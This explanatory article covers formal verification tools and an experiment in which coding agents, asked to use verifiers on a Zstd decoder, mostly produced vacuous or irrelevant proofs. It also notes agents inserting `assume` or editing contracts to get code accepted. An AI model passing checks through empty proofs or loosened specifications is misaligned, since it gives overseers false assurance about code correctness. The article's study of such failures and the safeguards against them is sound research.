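# Can language-model agents use verification tools on real code, or do they prove only trivial properties?

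## What does a verifier prove, and what must an agent supply?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. Researchers have verified operating-system kernels, storage systems and binary parsers in this way, usually with specialists and often over years. More recently, they have begun to hand parts of the work to agents. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a shell, a compiler and a verifier. It writes some code or a proof, runs the tool, and uses the error messages to revise its work. Agents produce code faster than people can review it, and an accepted proof would give people a reason to rely on that code without reading every line. The tool checks less than the word "verified" suggests, so the strength of that reason depends on exactly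 what was checked.

### A function and its contract

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Tests can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there are none (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *VerifyThisBench*). A function max(a, b) that returns the larger of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. A proof covers every pair at once because it treats a and b as symbols rather than particular numbers, but somebody must first write down what "the larger" means.

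In Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the systems language Rust, it looks like this:

```
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> (result: i32)
    ensures
        result >= a,
        result >= b,
        result == a || result == b,
{
    if a > b { a } else { b }
}
```

The three lines under `ensures` are the *postcondition*, which states what the function must guarantee about its result. A function can also have a *precondition*, written under `requires`, which states what it may assume about its inputs. Together they form a contract. Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, which introduces a similar notation for C, explains that each caller must guarantee the precondition, and that the function then guarantees the postcondition when it returns. Max works for any two integers, so its contract has no precondition.

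The postcondition needs its third line, which requires the result to equal one of the inputs, to rule out some wrong programs. *Formale Verifikation mit Frama-C* (Raffeck, Schuster and Ulbrich, 2021), a set of university exercises, includes a faulty max that always returns the largest representable integer. That number is at least a and at least b, so the function satisfies the first two lines but not the third. A UNSW reference card for Dafny, another verifier, omits the third line from its example postcondition for max on natural numbers, so a function returning a + b would satisfy it. A specification that some wrong programs also satisfy is called a *weak specification*.

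### From code to a logical formula

Verus does not run max. It works backwards from the postcondition and computes the least that must be true beforehand for the postcondition to hold afterwards, which computer scientists call the weakest precondition. Two rules are enough here, if we read each branch of the function as an assignment to `result`. For an assignment, substitute the assigned value into the condition. For an "if", require that the test being true implies whatever the first branch needs, and that the test being false implies whatever the second branch needs. Substituting a for `result` in one branch and b in the other gives:

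```
(a > b  ⇒  a ≥ a  and  a ≥ b  and  (a = a or a = b))
and
(a ≤ b  ⇒  b ≥ a  and  b ≥ b  and  (b = a or b = b))
```

Once trivially true conditions such as a ≥ a are removed, the remaining conditions are that a > b implies a ≥ b and that a ≤ b implies b ≥ a. Both hold for all integers.

This formula is called the *verification condition*. In *Verus*, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) describe how the tool of that name generates such formulas from annotated Rust and sends them to Z3, an automatic solver for logical statements about integers, arrays and the like. Z3 looks for values of a and b that make the formula false. If it can show that none exist, Verus accepts the function. If the programmer had typed a < b in the test by mistake, the first half of the formula would be "a < b implies a ≥ b", which is false when a is 0 and b is 1, and Verus would reject the function.

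Many functions need a precondition. A chapter of the Verus guide, *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, develops one for `octuple`, which multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight through three successive additions. Verus at first rejects the function because an addition could overflow the range of −128 to 127, as 100 + 100 does, for example. All three additions are safe exactly when −16 ≤ x < 16, which covers 32 of the 256 possible inputs, and the proof succeeds once this condition is added. Within a verified program, the other inputs can't cause an overflow, because Verus also checks every call and rejects `octuple(20)`. But Verus erases contracts before compilation, so unverified code can still pass 20 to the compiled function, where the last addition overflows.

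Verus checks one function at a time. When it checks a function that calls `octuple`, it uses the contract of `octuple` and ignores the body. Without a postcondition on `octuple`, Verus cannot prove even that `octuple(10)` is 80. Checking functions separately keeps the formulas small enough for the solver, but it also means that a guarantee about a whole program needs contracts on functions at every level of the call chain.

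Acceptance means that the result satisfies the postcondition for every input the precondition allows. Verus reports acceptance with a line such as "1 verified, 0 errors", which is the same for the three-clause contract and the two-clause one.

Max is also easy because it has no loop. Solvers usually cannot find proofs by induction, so for a loop the user must supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before and after every pass. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that counts the digits in a text. Its specification is one postcondition and a recursive definition of the count, while its proof needs three invariants and two further hints to the solver. One invariant states the obvious fact that the count never exceeds the number of characters read so far, but without it Verus cannot rule out that the counter overflows. When an agent "proves" something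 in Verus, it mostly writes invariants and hints of this kind.

### Three families of tools

Verus, Dafny and Nagini (for Python) are *verifiers*, tools in which the user annotates a program and an automatic solver does most of the reasoning. In Verus, the annotations are part of the Rust source, so no external tool has to translate the program first (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025, *Tunable Automation*).

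A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Coq (now Rocq) or Isabelle, leaves more of the proof to the user, who states a theorem and writes out the steps while the tool checks each one. For max, the theorem would be the three clauses preceded by "for all a and b". One step splits the proof into the cases a > b and a ≤ b, and further steps prove each case. Yang and colleagues think this helps automation because a proof assistant shows what remains to be proved after every step, which makes it easier to judge whether the step helped. They contrast this with Verus, which reports the condition that failed but gives little idea of how far the proof is from complete. Lean can also express mathematics well beyond what a solver can handle alone.

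But Lean does not read Rust. To prove something about a Rust function, somebody must either run it through a separate translator or rewrite it by hand in Lean, and a hand-written version is a *formal model*: a simplified description of a program, separate from the code that runs. (Lean is a programming language too, so one can write a program in Lean, prove things about it and run that same program. Most existing software is not in Lean.)

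*Model checkers* search the behaviours of a program or a design for a violation. Kani does this for Rust. The user writes a short harness that calls max on arbitrary values of a and b and asserts the three clauses, and Kani searches for values that break an assertion. For a function without loops, the search covers every input. Kani generally unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so the user often has to cap the size of the input, and the result then holds only up to that cap.

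TLA+ is further from the code because it is a language for describing designs. The user describes a system, such as a group of servers that must agree on a value, as a set of starting states and permitted steps. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, then explores every state that a given number of servers, such as three, can reach. This is a good way to find flaws in a protocol before anyone implements it, but it can't find a wrong array index in the implementation because TLC checks only the design.

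### Four jobs, one of them checked

Useful verification requires choosing which code to verify, stating the right property, proving it, and making sure the proof applies to the code that will run. The tool checks the proof, but the person or agent using the tool must do the other three tasks.

Proofs take so much work that nobody verifies everything, so the choice of what to verify matters. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) reports 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of implementation across its case studies, about five to one. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a kernel verified with Verus, reports a ratio of 3.32 to one, and verifying some 6,000 lines took a year and a half of one person's work. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) concerns a library of about 34,000 functions and cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems, the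 largest of which covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines. A correct proof about a helper function that no one was likely to get wrong uses up effort and leaves the risky code unverified.

It is hard to check that a property is stated correctly, because there is nothing formal to check it against. *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification*, part of the documentation for HAMR, a toolchain that translates contracts from a modelling notation into Verus, explains that a proof shows that code satisfies its contract but not that the contract captures the intent, so an incorrect or incomplete contract can still pass verification. The extreme case is a *vacuous proof*, which a tool accepts although it establishes nothing about the program, for example because its conclusion repeats its assumption.

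Even the contract for max is incomplete. Prevosto first presents it as complete and then withdraws the claim, because the postcondition does not forbid a C function to overwrite some other variable while computing the right answer. Ruling that out requires a separate clause. Prevosto says that how complete a specification must be depends on the context. A library function that anyone may call needs a more complete one than a function with a few known callers. That seems right, and it means that writing a specification requires knowing how people will use the code, which may not be clear from the code itself.

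A proof may not concern the code that runs, even when the tool works directly on Rust. The first example in the Verus guide, which is there only to introduce the syntax, defines a function `min` and proves the mirror image of our contract: the result is at most each input and equal to one of them. Verus prints "1 verified, 0 errors". But this `min` is a specification function over unbounded mathematical integers, and Verus erases it and the assertions about it before compilation, so the compiled program does nothing. If `octuple` were defined in the same style, Verus could prove it correct for every integer, with no precondition, because arithmetic in specifications never overflows, even though the 8-bit version that ships still overflows at 16.

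Studies of agents differ in how many of these jobs they leave to the agent, which affects what their results show. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) took functions from existing verified systems, kept the code and contracts, deleted the proofs and had agents write new ones. The agents were told not to change any contract or executable code, and a second program checks for violations, because Verus would accept a function that met a contract the agent had loosened. A high success rate on such tasks is evidence only about writing proofs. Deng and colleagues give the agent a description in English and require it to write the specification, code and proof. In a September 2026 experiment on Zstd, a data-compression format, agents with access to Verus, Lean and other tools mostly proved irrelevant properties, a failure that no benchmark with ready-made contracts could have shown.

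### What an accepted proof still rests on

Even if someone does all four jobs well, the result still depends on things that nobody has proved. For their own tool, Lattuada and colleagues list these as the top-level specification, the verifier, the solvers it uses and the Rust compiler.

A bug in Verus could produce a formula that does not match the code. A bug in Z3 could make it accept a false formula, and according to slides from the Topos Institute, Z3 does not produce a certified proof for Verus that another program could recheck. Lean has an advantage here because a small kernel rechecks every finished proof, however the user or agent produced it. Verus also relies on the Rust compiler to translate the verified source into machine code. The compiler's borrow checker, which controls which parts of a program may access a piece of data, supplies facts about memory that Verus does not recheck.

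A proof can also depend on assumptions that the user has written in. Another chapter of the Verus guide, *Assumptions and trusted components*, lists the ways to add them. The crudest is the statement `assume`, which makes the solver take a claim as given. After `assume(false)`, Verus will accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Programmers use `assume` as a placeholder while they work on a proof and should remove it at the end. The marker `external_body` is more permanent. It makes Verus rely on a function's contract and skip the body, which is normal for input and output or for calls into unverified libraries. If the contract is wrong, everything that depends on it may be wrong too, and only testing will check the body.

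An agent told to get a file through the verifier can also use these as shortcuts. Yang and colleagues built a filter into AutoVerus to reject candidate proofs in which the model had added an `assume` or edited the specification. These shortcuts are fairly easy to catch, since a reviewer can search the source for a few keywords and compare the contracts with the originals. But when the agent wrote the contract, there is no original to compare it with, and the reviewer has to work out what the contract should have been.

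## What did agents do when told to use a verifier while writing new code?

In September 2026 Dan Luu, a programmer who has published a series of experiments on coding agents, tested what happens when a prompt only names a technique. Agents had to implement Zstd from scratch in Rust, and each group got a short extra instruction such as "Use Lean 4" or "Use property-based testing". An agent told to use a verifier therefore had to do all four jobs itself, from choosing what to verify to making sure that the proof applied to the program it handed in. The agents produced proofs that the tools accepted, but by Luu's account most of these proofs were about irrelevant properties, and they rarely concerned the Rust code.

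### The task and the thirty conditions

A Zstd file stores data partly as new bytes and partly as instructions to copy stretches that have already appeared. Zstd compresses both with entropy coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. It uses two methods for this, Huffman coding and finite state entropy (FSE). An implementation has to get many small calculations on bits and bytes exactly right.

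Luu had already used the task to compare programming languages. In that version, each agent received the RFC, the public document that defines the format, and its list of corrections, and had to write a complete decoder in a container without internet access. Each decoder was then scored on 34 tests that the agents never saw. Luu meant the tests to cover cases that a reader can easily derive from the RFC, and did not try to include the extreme corner cases that can go unnoticed in a mature program for years.

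For the new experiment, Luu kept the language fixed and varied the instruction. He used 26 prompts and four skill files, which are instructions that an agent can open when a task seems to call for them. Nine of the prompts named formal tools: the verifiers Verus and Creusot, the theorem provers Lean 4 and ACL2, a set of automatic solvers, and four tools that search for violations (Kani, Alloy, Spin and TLA+). Most of the others named testing techniques or libraries. The default prompt added no instruction, and another, which Luu included as a joke, told the agent to make no mistakes.

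The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort settings, medium and xhigh. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each setting, for about 4,800 runs in all. His main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test, so a program that failed one test counted the same as one that failed twenty.

Before looking at the results, he wrote down predictions, including a 52% chance that formal methods would do no better than the rest. He considers formal methods effective, but he expected good testing to do equally well on a problem of this size. He also thought AI companies might have neglected testing and trained their models heavily on formal tools because those tools are fashionable, in which case the formal conditions could have done much better.

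### Verus, Creusot, Lean, ACL2 and the solvers

Luu reports that the agents used Verus to state and prove abstract facts about quantities that occur in Zstd, and that they proved few of them. They didn't try attaching Verus contracts to the functions of their own programs. A typical fact was that an operation stays in bounds if it is given a valid cursor, index or distance. Luu doesn't object to proving this, but the agents' programs seldom went wrong there. A decoder also reads the copy distance from compressed data, so a theorem that assumes a valid distance doesn't show that the program read the right number.

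Many of the other Verus proofs were vacuous because their conclusion repeated the assumption. When agents did prove a non-vacuous property, they usually chose a simple one and avoided the parts of the code where a bug was likely.

When effort rose from medium to xhigh, agents put far more work into ordinary tests but only a little more into Verus. At medium effort, the Verus condition had the lowest share of perfect runs and the lowest average number of tests passed of all thirty conditions. At xhigh, it scored only slightly below average and was much cheaper than average. Luu attributes the improvement to the additional tests.

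Creusot is another verifier for annotated Rust. Luu says only that agents did not use it effectively and gives no counts or examples, so the experiment provides little information about Creusot beyond its score.

The Lean agents mostly proved arithmetic facts that didn't involve the risky parts of the code. Lean finished fifth from the bottom, although Luu had expected it to do well among the formal tools, again because its popularity might have led AI companies to train on it.

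The ACL2 agents, too, mostly proved things with little bearing on whether the program was correct. Their score is also hard to interpret, because ACL2 ran out of memory in many runs, even with 192 GiB available, and Luu excluded those runs. If the agents that relied most on ACL2 were the ones that ran out of memory, the remaining runs show what agents achieve when they hardly use it. The exclusion may also have raised the score by removing weaker programs, if struggling agents were more likely to start a hopeless search. Luu says only that the bias is opaque, and its direction can't be determined without the excluded runs.

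In the solver condition, agents had Z3, cvc5 and Yices, and had to write the formulas themselves. They mostly used the solvers for side calculations, such as working out the range of an FSE state or checking the arithmetic of a header. That is a sensible use of a solver, but it doesn't check that the program performs the same calculation. Some agents proved properties of a two-byte calculation and then wrote the calculation incorrectly in Rust.

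### Kani, Alloy, Spin and TLA+

Kani came closest to what a verification engineer would want. Agents applied it to the Zstd code that would actually run more often than they did any other formal tool, though still only occasionally and mostly in superficial ways. In one of 160 runs, Kani caught a non-trivial bug and the agent changed the Rust code as a result. This shows that agents can use Kani productively, but one success in 160 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 3.4%. The Kani condition was also noticeably more expensive than the others, apparently because agents repeatedly read Kani's output.

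Alloy checks a model written in its own language, within size limits that the user sets. The Alloy agents modelled things closer to the Zstd algorithm than the Verus agents did, though Luu thought they were still the wrong things to model. In one run, Alloy found a counterexample, and the agent added a safeguard to its Rust program. The counterexample depended on a number overflowing 8 bits, but the program stored that number in 64 bits, where no possible input could make it overflow, so the safeguard only made the code more complicated. This is the reverse of `octuple`, where reasoning about unbounded integers hid a real overflow.

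In another Alloy run, the agent wrote an incorrect specification and corrected it only after an ordinary test of related behaviour failed. Luu thinks a correct specification might have led the agent to write the right code the first time. He saw some runs where that may have happened, but could not establish that Alloy had prevented a bug in any of them.

Luu could make a more direct comparison among the agents using Spin. Some modelled a class of behaviour that the hidden tests covered, and others didn't. The agents that had modelled it were no more likely to pass those tests.

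The TLA+ agents followed the instruction most visibly. In 159 of 160 runs they built a model, usually one that treats Zstd as a state machine. In 30 runs the model covered entropy coding, where bugs were common. TLC sometimes found an error in a model, which the agent then corrected. But Luu found no case in which a problem in TLA+ led to a change in the Rust code, and runs with more sophisticated models did not generally produce more correct programs.

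A TLA+ model can be checked against the program it describes. An article published by SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models write TLA+ models of existing systems. The benchmark records what the real code does as it runs and compares those traces with the model, which distinguishes a model of the actual system from one that "just recites the textbook". Luu describes no such comparison in his TLA+ runs. The agents usually wrote their models after they had written much of the program and its tests, and a model written that late can only help if somebody compares it with the program.

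The task was also a poor fit for TLA+ and Spin. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that such tools are valuable for checking subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism or events several steps apart. A program that decodes one file from beginning to end has little concurrency or nondeterminism, so even an expert might have found few bugs in it with TLA+. Verus, Creusot and Kani were better suited to the task, since people use them to check the kind of index arithmetic and bit manipulation that Zstd is full of.

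### Where the correctness came from

In the formal conditions, the agents relied mainly on ordinary unit tests, written with Rust's built-in framework, to get their programs right. They did the formal work in addition to this testing, usually late, so it is doubtful that the proofs did much to raise or lower a condition's score.

Verus's last place is an example. Verus agents did much worse than others on two features, one of which was a table used when the compressed data is split into four streams. They wrote a test for it in 89 of 160 runs, exactly as often as the default agents, but their tests more often contained wrong expected results or inputs too easy to reveal a mistake. Nothing about Verus should make agents write worse unit tests, and Luu suggests this may be a coincidence.

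In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol agents were asked to choose whatever testing methods seemed appropriate. They had formal verification tools available but did not use them. They wrote standard unit tests and, in a few runs, did a little fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs. When told to use a verifier on this task, they used it for something marginal.

The agents were not much better with techniques that involve no proof. QuickCheck is a library for property-based testing, in which the programmer states a property and the library tests it on many generated inputs. All the agents told to use QuickCheck did so, but in 63 of 160 runs they checked only one property. Differential testing means running several implementations on the same input and comparing the results, but no agent told to use it wrote two full implementations. Agents told to use the rstest library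 wrote their usual unit tests inside it and ignored its distinctive features.

Agents that used fuzzing mostly sent random bytes, which a decoder rejects almost at once. In ten of the 160 runs, they generated random inputs with the structure of real Zstd data, and they found real bugs in five of those ten. That is a poor yield, though one of the better ones in the experiment.

This evidence counts against the simplest explanation of the Verus and Lean results, that proofs are too hard for the model. Fuzzing with structured inputs isn't hard for a model that can write a Zstd decoder, but agents rarely did it. Luu says agents apply a technique superficially and leave out the part that makes it worth using.

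The instruction to use test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass, had a larger effect on behaviour. Agents given this instruction had at least one failing test before doing substantial implementation in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of the 160 default runs, and they wrote twice as many tests. But their programs were correct less often than those of the default agents. The agents had clearly changed how they worked, so the poor result can't be explained by their ignoring the instruction.

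### How much the ranking can bear

Luu lists the conditions from worst to best and warns readers not to draw strong conclusions from the order. These are the places of the formal tools and of the default:

| Condition | Place among 30 | Remarks on score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| ACL2 | 4 | many runs left out because they exhausted the memory |
| Kani | 5 | noticeably higher cost |
| Default (no instruction) | 9 | well above average |
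| TLA+ | 12 | a little above average at medium, more so at xhigh |
| SMT solvers | 13 | no better than the default |
| Creusot | 18 | |
| Spin | 23 | moderately below average at both settings, lower cost |
| Lean 4 | 26 | |
| Alloy | 29 | poor at both settings |
| Verus | 30 | lowest at medium, slightly below average at xhigh |

Only ACL2 and Kani scored above the default. Luu would be surprised if ACL2 had caused its good result, since agents mostly used it for things that did not matter. Kani's single useful catch could account for at most one extra perfect run in 160, or 0.6 percentage points.

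Luu's chart shows the pass rates on an axis from 55% to 85%. If two conditions have the same true pass rate p and n runs each, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is

√(2p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 80, the standard error of the difference is 7.2 percentage points. It ranges from about 8 points at the bottom of the axis to about 6 at the top. Combining the two effort settings doubles the number of runs and reduces it to about 5 points. By the usual 95% standard, a single comparison planned in advance needs a gap of about 14 points at one effort setting, or 10 points with both combined, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

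Because Luu made many comparisons, a gap must be larger to count as evidence. If he compared the other 29 conditions with the default, one or two would pass the 95% standard by luck even if no instruction had any effect. A standard correction for 29 comparisons raises the required gap to about 16 points with both effort settings combined. The extremes of the ranking are even less reliable. If all 30 conditions had a true pass rate of 70%, the best and worst at one effort setting would still typically differ by about 20 points by chance. Verus's last place is therefore weak evidence that an instruction to use Verus does harm.

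Two pairs of conditions allow a check on this without a formula. Luu could not distinguish the behaviour of agents told to make no mistakes from the default, yet that condition ranked sixth, three places above the default. Every agent told to use property-based testing in general chose the Proptest library, so that condition repeated the separate Proptest condition, and the two came second and third. Their similar ranks are mildly encouraging for Proptest, which Luu found sometimes helped agents catch bugs. A short skill file that Luu wrote ranked first, though agents ignored a good part of it.

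The chart's uncertainty ellipses cover 50%, so the true value should lie outside an ellipse about half the time. A reader used to 95% intervals will overestimate how well the conditions are separated.

By the same arithmetic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. If a formal tool raised the pass rate by five points, 160 runs would usually be too few to show it. No formal tool clearly beat giving no instruction, but that doesn't show that the tools made no difference.

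The evidence for what agents did with the tools is stronger than the evidence for how the conditions rank. Agents produced a TLA+ model in 159 runs, with no known case of the model changing the code, and a shift of a few points in pass rate wouldn't affect that finding. If Luu examined all 160 runs and none contained a given behaviour, the true rate is probably below 2%. But he doesn't explain how he went through the runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable a statement such as "I didn't find an instance" is. He did try having language models analyse the results, and found their analysis poor and full of basic reasoning errors.

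### One model, one task and a quick write-up

All the detailed results come from one model in one coding tool. Luu also ran agents at max, a higher effort setting than xhigh, and found the results highly correlated with those at xhigh. He ran some evaluations on other material, including the RFC for the email protocol IMAP, where test-driven development again did worse. He reports nothing about formal tools from those evaluations, so the evidence on verifiers comes only from Zstd. Luu says of his comparison of languages that failures on a task like this are often idiosyncratic and may not carry over to the next one.

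The scoring suits testing better than proof. A proof's advantage is that it also covers inputs nobody thought of, and a suite of a few dozen cases derived from the RFC will seldom include those. Luu mentions that he once found a data-corruption bug in the official Zstd program, which is well tested. An agent that had proved its decoder free of such a bug would not have scored any higher in this experiment. This put the formal conditions at little disadvantage, because the agents proved so little about their code, but it would matter if the experiment were repeated with agents that use the tools well.

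Luu says he wrote the post quickly, and he put off describing the experimental details. These include the exact prompts, so another researcher can't repeat the runs or judge how much an instruction contained beyond the name of a tool. The earlier version of the task also gives some reason for caution. Agents had set up that evaluation for him, and he had over 100 faults in it fixed, counting a fault once for each language it affected. He expected that more remained, and did not publish the code. In the new experiment, a couple of results looked striking at first but came from errors in the set-up. After correcting them, he was left with a mostly negative result.

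He also says that he has never used a tool like Verus, that he judged the agents' work after reading its tutorial, and that Alloy is well outside his expertise. His background is in testing, including a period as a verification engineer in the chip industry. His inexperience with Verus could have led him to overlook merit in a proof or misjudge what an expert would have attempted. This inexperience matters less for his central claim, because comparing the properties that agents proved with the tests that their programs failed doesn't require knowing how to write a Verus proof.

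Wayne independently reached a similar conclusion six months before Luu's post. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, he looked at TLA+ and Alloy specifications that beginners had written with AI and found that they checked only "obvious properties". In the project he examined most closely, the Alloy file did not compile, and its two assertions only restated a definition. He says he sees the problem in almost every AI-written specification of this kind. Wayne had no control group and did not count systematically, but he has the expertise in these tools that Luu lacks, and the specifications came from people's own projects.

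### Should a person have written the specification?

Readers who discussed Luu's post online objected that he had given agents a tool without giving them anything to verify, which they thought was unlikely to make the code more correct. In their view, formal methods are useful when a person specifies at least part of what the program must do and the agent has to prove that its code does it. One reader proposed an experiment in which a person writes a high-level specification for a non-trivial system and the agent must produce an implementation that provably satisfies it. Another, who had tried Verus, said that an agent left to itself writes a specification that restates the existing code. This reader reported that getting plausible specifications took a lot of work, but that Claude then had no trouble with the proofs and the exercise uncovered a few interesting bugs.

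The developers of F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, recommend a similar division of labour. Their *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* describes a change of 253 commits across hundreds of files, which agents wrote against interfaces designed by human experts. The types in those interfaces state what the code must do, so the verifier could reject work that did not meet them. The agents had existing proofs in the project to copy from, and a separate audit covered matters outside the specification, such as speed. This account comes from the project's own developers and has no comparison group, but the work is far larger than anything the agents proved about Zstd.

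The objection is right that Luu's experiment shows almost nothing about how well agents would manage a hard proof about their own code, because his agents failed at choosing and stating properties and never got that far. But that doesn't mean the experiment was badly designed. Many people will use these tools as Luu did in his prompts, by naming one and hoping the agent knows the rest. Other readers defended the experiment on this ground, as a test of what agents do for someone without expertise.

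For Zstd, the proposed remedy would also take a lot of work. The agents already had a good specification in English. A complete formal version would have to define the meaning of every field and code in the format, and writing it would take much of the same thinking as writing a decoder. A partial specification, such as one that covers only the order in which the program reads bits, would take less work, but somebody has to know where bugs are likely in order to choose what it covers. Luu found that agents can often identify the risky areas when asked, so a person might not have to. But in these runs, agents seldom went on to turn a risky area into a property worth proving.

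It is also unclear how much expertise the person needs. Wayne has noticed that he can usually get more interesting specifications out of a language model than his clients can, and he asks how much the model helps if one must already know formal methods to direct it. Even with his expertise, he and a client once tried and failed to get Claude to write a good property about what a system must eventually do, or about how it may change from one step to the next. Luu's experience with ordinary testing is more hopeful. He can often correct an agent's work by looking at what it has done and writing a few more sentences of direction. His experiment did not test this, because every run was a single turn with no human feedback.

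As of early October 2026, no developer of Verus, Lean, Kani or the other tools appears to have published a reply to Luu, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The closest thing to a counterexample is a claim by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that Claude Opus could use TLA+ to find race conditions in code. Wayne passed it on in his newsletter, *Computer Things*, at the end of September. A race condition is a bug that appears only when concurrent operations happen in an unlucky order, so looking for one is a much better use of TLA+ than modelling a decoder. If the claim holds up, Claude Opus has produced what Luu looked for in 160 TLA+ runs and did not find, a formal model that exposed a fault in a real program.

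## When is an accepted proof empty or beside the point?

Verus correctly accepted the proofs that Luu's agents wrote. A verifier checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and in an empty proof it does. The fault is in what the agent chose to state. The conclusion may repeat the assumptions, or the assumptions may contradict each other. The specification may allow wrong programs, or copy a mistake from the code. The proof may also be about something other than the program that runs. Checking for most of these faults takes little effort, but an empty proof can pass several of the checks.

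### A conclusion that repeats its assumptions

Luu prints the contract of one of the vacuous Verus proofs. With a letter beside each condition, it reads:

```
requires
    0 < a <= window,    // A
    0 < b <= window,    // B
    0 < c <= window,    // C
ensures
    0 < c <= window,    // C again
    0 < a <= window,    // A again
    0 < b <= window,    // B again
```

The verification condition is (A and B and C) ⇒ (C and A and B), which holds whatever the letters stand for. The solver can therefore prove it without using any facts about windows or the meaning of "≤".

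Luu doesn't explain what the agent wanted to prove, but the order of the conclusions suggests a possible goal. A Zstd decoder stores three recent copy distances because compressed files often reuse one. When a file reuses the third, the decoder moves it to the front, so the list a, b, c becomes c, a, b. Each distance must stay within the window, the stretch of recent output that the decoder can copy from. The agent may have wanted to show that all three distances remain valid after the move, but its statement includes only three unchanged numbers and doesn't represent the list or the move.

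A useful contract would be on the Rust function that updates the list and would require the new list to be exactly c, a, b. It would rule out returning c, b, a, an easy mistake that leaves every distance inside the window.

A check for contradictory assumptions would find no problem with the agent's preconditions, since setting all four numbers to 1 satisfies them. The case better fits the definition of inherent vacuity from model checking. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if it can be changed into a simpler equivalent, and shows that such a specification holds vacuously in every system. Here the simpler equivalent is the postcondition `true`, which every program satisfies.

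A reviewer can test for an empty proof by replacing the function's result with an arbitrary value and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on what the function computes. If it fails, the contract restricts the result, though perhaps only slightly.

### Assumptions that cannot all be true

Verus also accepts this function:

```
fn impossible(x: i32) -> (result: i32)
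    requires
        x < 3,
        x > 5,
    ensures
        result == 1,
        result == 2,
{
    0
}
```

The function returns 0, although its postcondition requires the result to equal both 1 and 2. The proof is still accepted because the precondition requires x to be both below 3 and above 5, which is impossible. An implication with a false first half is true, so "If x is below 3 and above 5, then 0 equals 1" holds for every x, and it would hold with any other conclusion too.

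A real contradiction is usually harder to see. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny. A function `Find` looks for a value in a list between two positions, and Dafny assumes its contract is true because the function has no body yet. The contract says that the result is a position strictly between the two given ones. The example then calls `Find` on the list 42, 43 with positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the contract is false for this call, and from it Dafny proves that the list contains 45. By default, Dafny gives no warning.

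If a function's precondition is contradictory, the verifier rejects every call to it from verified code, which exposes the contradiction. An isolated lemma has no callers, so this safeguard doesn't apply to it.

Hardware engineers met the same problem in the 1990s, when they began to use model checkers on chip designs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) traces the idea to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in 1994, and to work by Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research lab in 1997. The standard example is the rule that an acknowledgment must follow every request. A system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this rule vacuously, even if it could never send an acknowledgment. The IBM group reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that each such pass pointed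 to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment.

*Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) explains why people overlooked these cases. When a property fails, a model checker usually prints a counterexample that an engineer can study, but when the property holds, most model checkers give the engineer nothing further to examine.

The early test for vacuity changes part of the specification and runs the model checker again. In the example, an engineer replaces "an acknowledgment follows" with "false", so the altered rule can hold only if no request ever occurs. If the model checker accepts this rule too, the original result did not depend on acknowledgments. Gurfinkel and Chechik explain that one extra run is enough for a part that appears only once in the specification.

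Program verifiers have a similar check. The user or the tool inserts `assert false` at various points. If the verifier can prove this assertion, either the assumptions contradict each other or no run can reach that point. Tomb and Joshi list Boogie (which Dafny relies on), Why3 and Frama-C among the verifiers that offer this check.

Certora, a verifier for programs that run on a blockchain, also has such checks, but they are off by default. In one of Certora's examples, a specification for a token begins with a query that the token's code always rejects, so no run reaches the assertion and the specification passes. Inserting `assert false` exposes the mistake, because the verifier accepts even that. But a specification passes this check if any input reaches the assertions, even a trivial one.

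Sources differ on how seriously to take vacuity warnings. An early IBM study found that every vacuous pass mattered, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers considered some of them harmless. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* recommends starting with the basic checks because the advanced ones also flag correct rules. A person, or at least another agent, therefore needs to investigate each warning.

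A solver can also miss a contradiction in the preconditions, so a concrete input that meets them is stronger evidence that they are consistent than the solver's failure to prove `false`. In Verus, the user can test an input by writing a call such as `octuple(10)`, which Verus accepts only if 10 meets the preconditions.

Tomb and Joshi built a broader check into Dafny. They label each assumption, goal and line of code, and have the solver report which ones it used in the proof. If the proof didn't use the goal itself, the assumptions must contradict each other. If it didn't use a line of code, that line could change without breaking the proof. Their example is a binary search with no postcondition, so Dafny proves only that array accesses stay in bounds. That proof doesn't use the two return statements, so the function could return any number and still pass.

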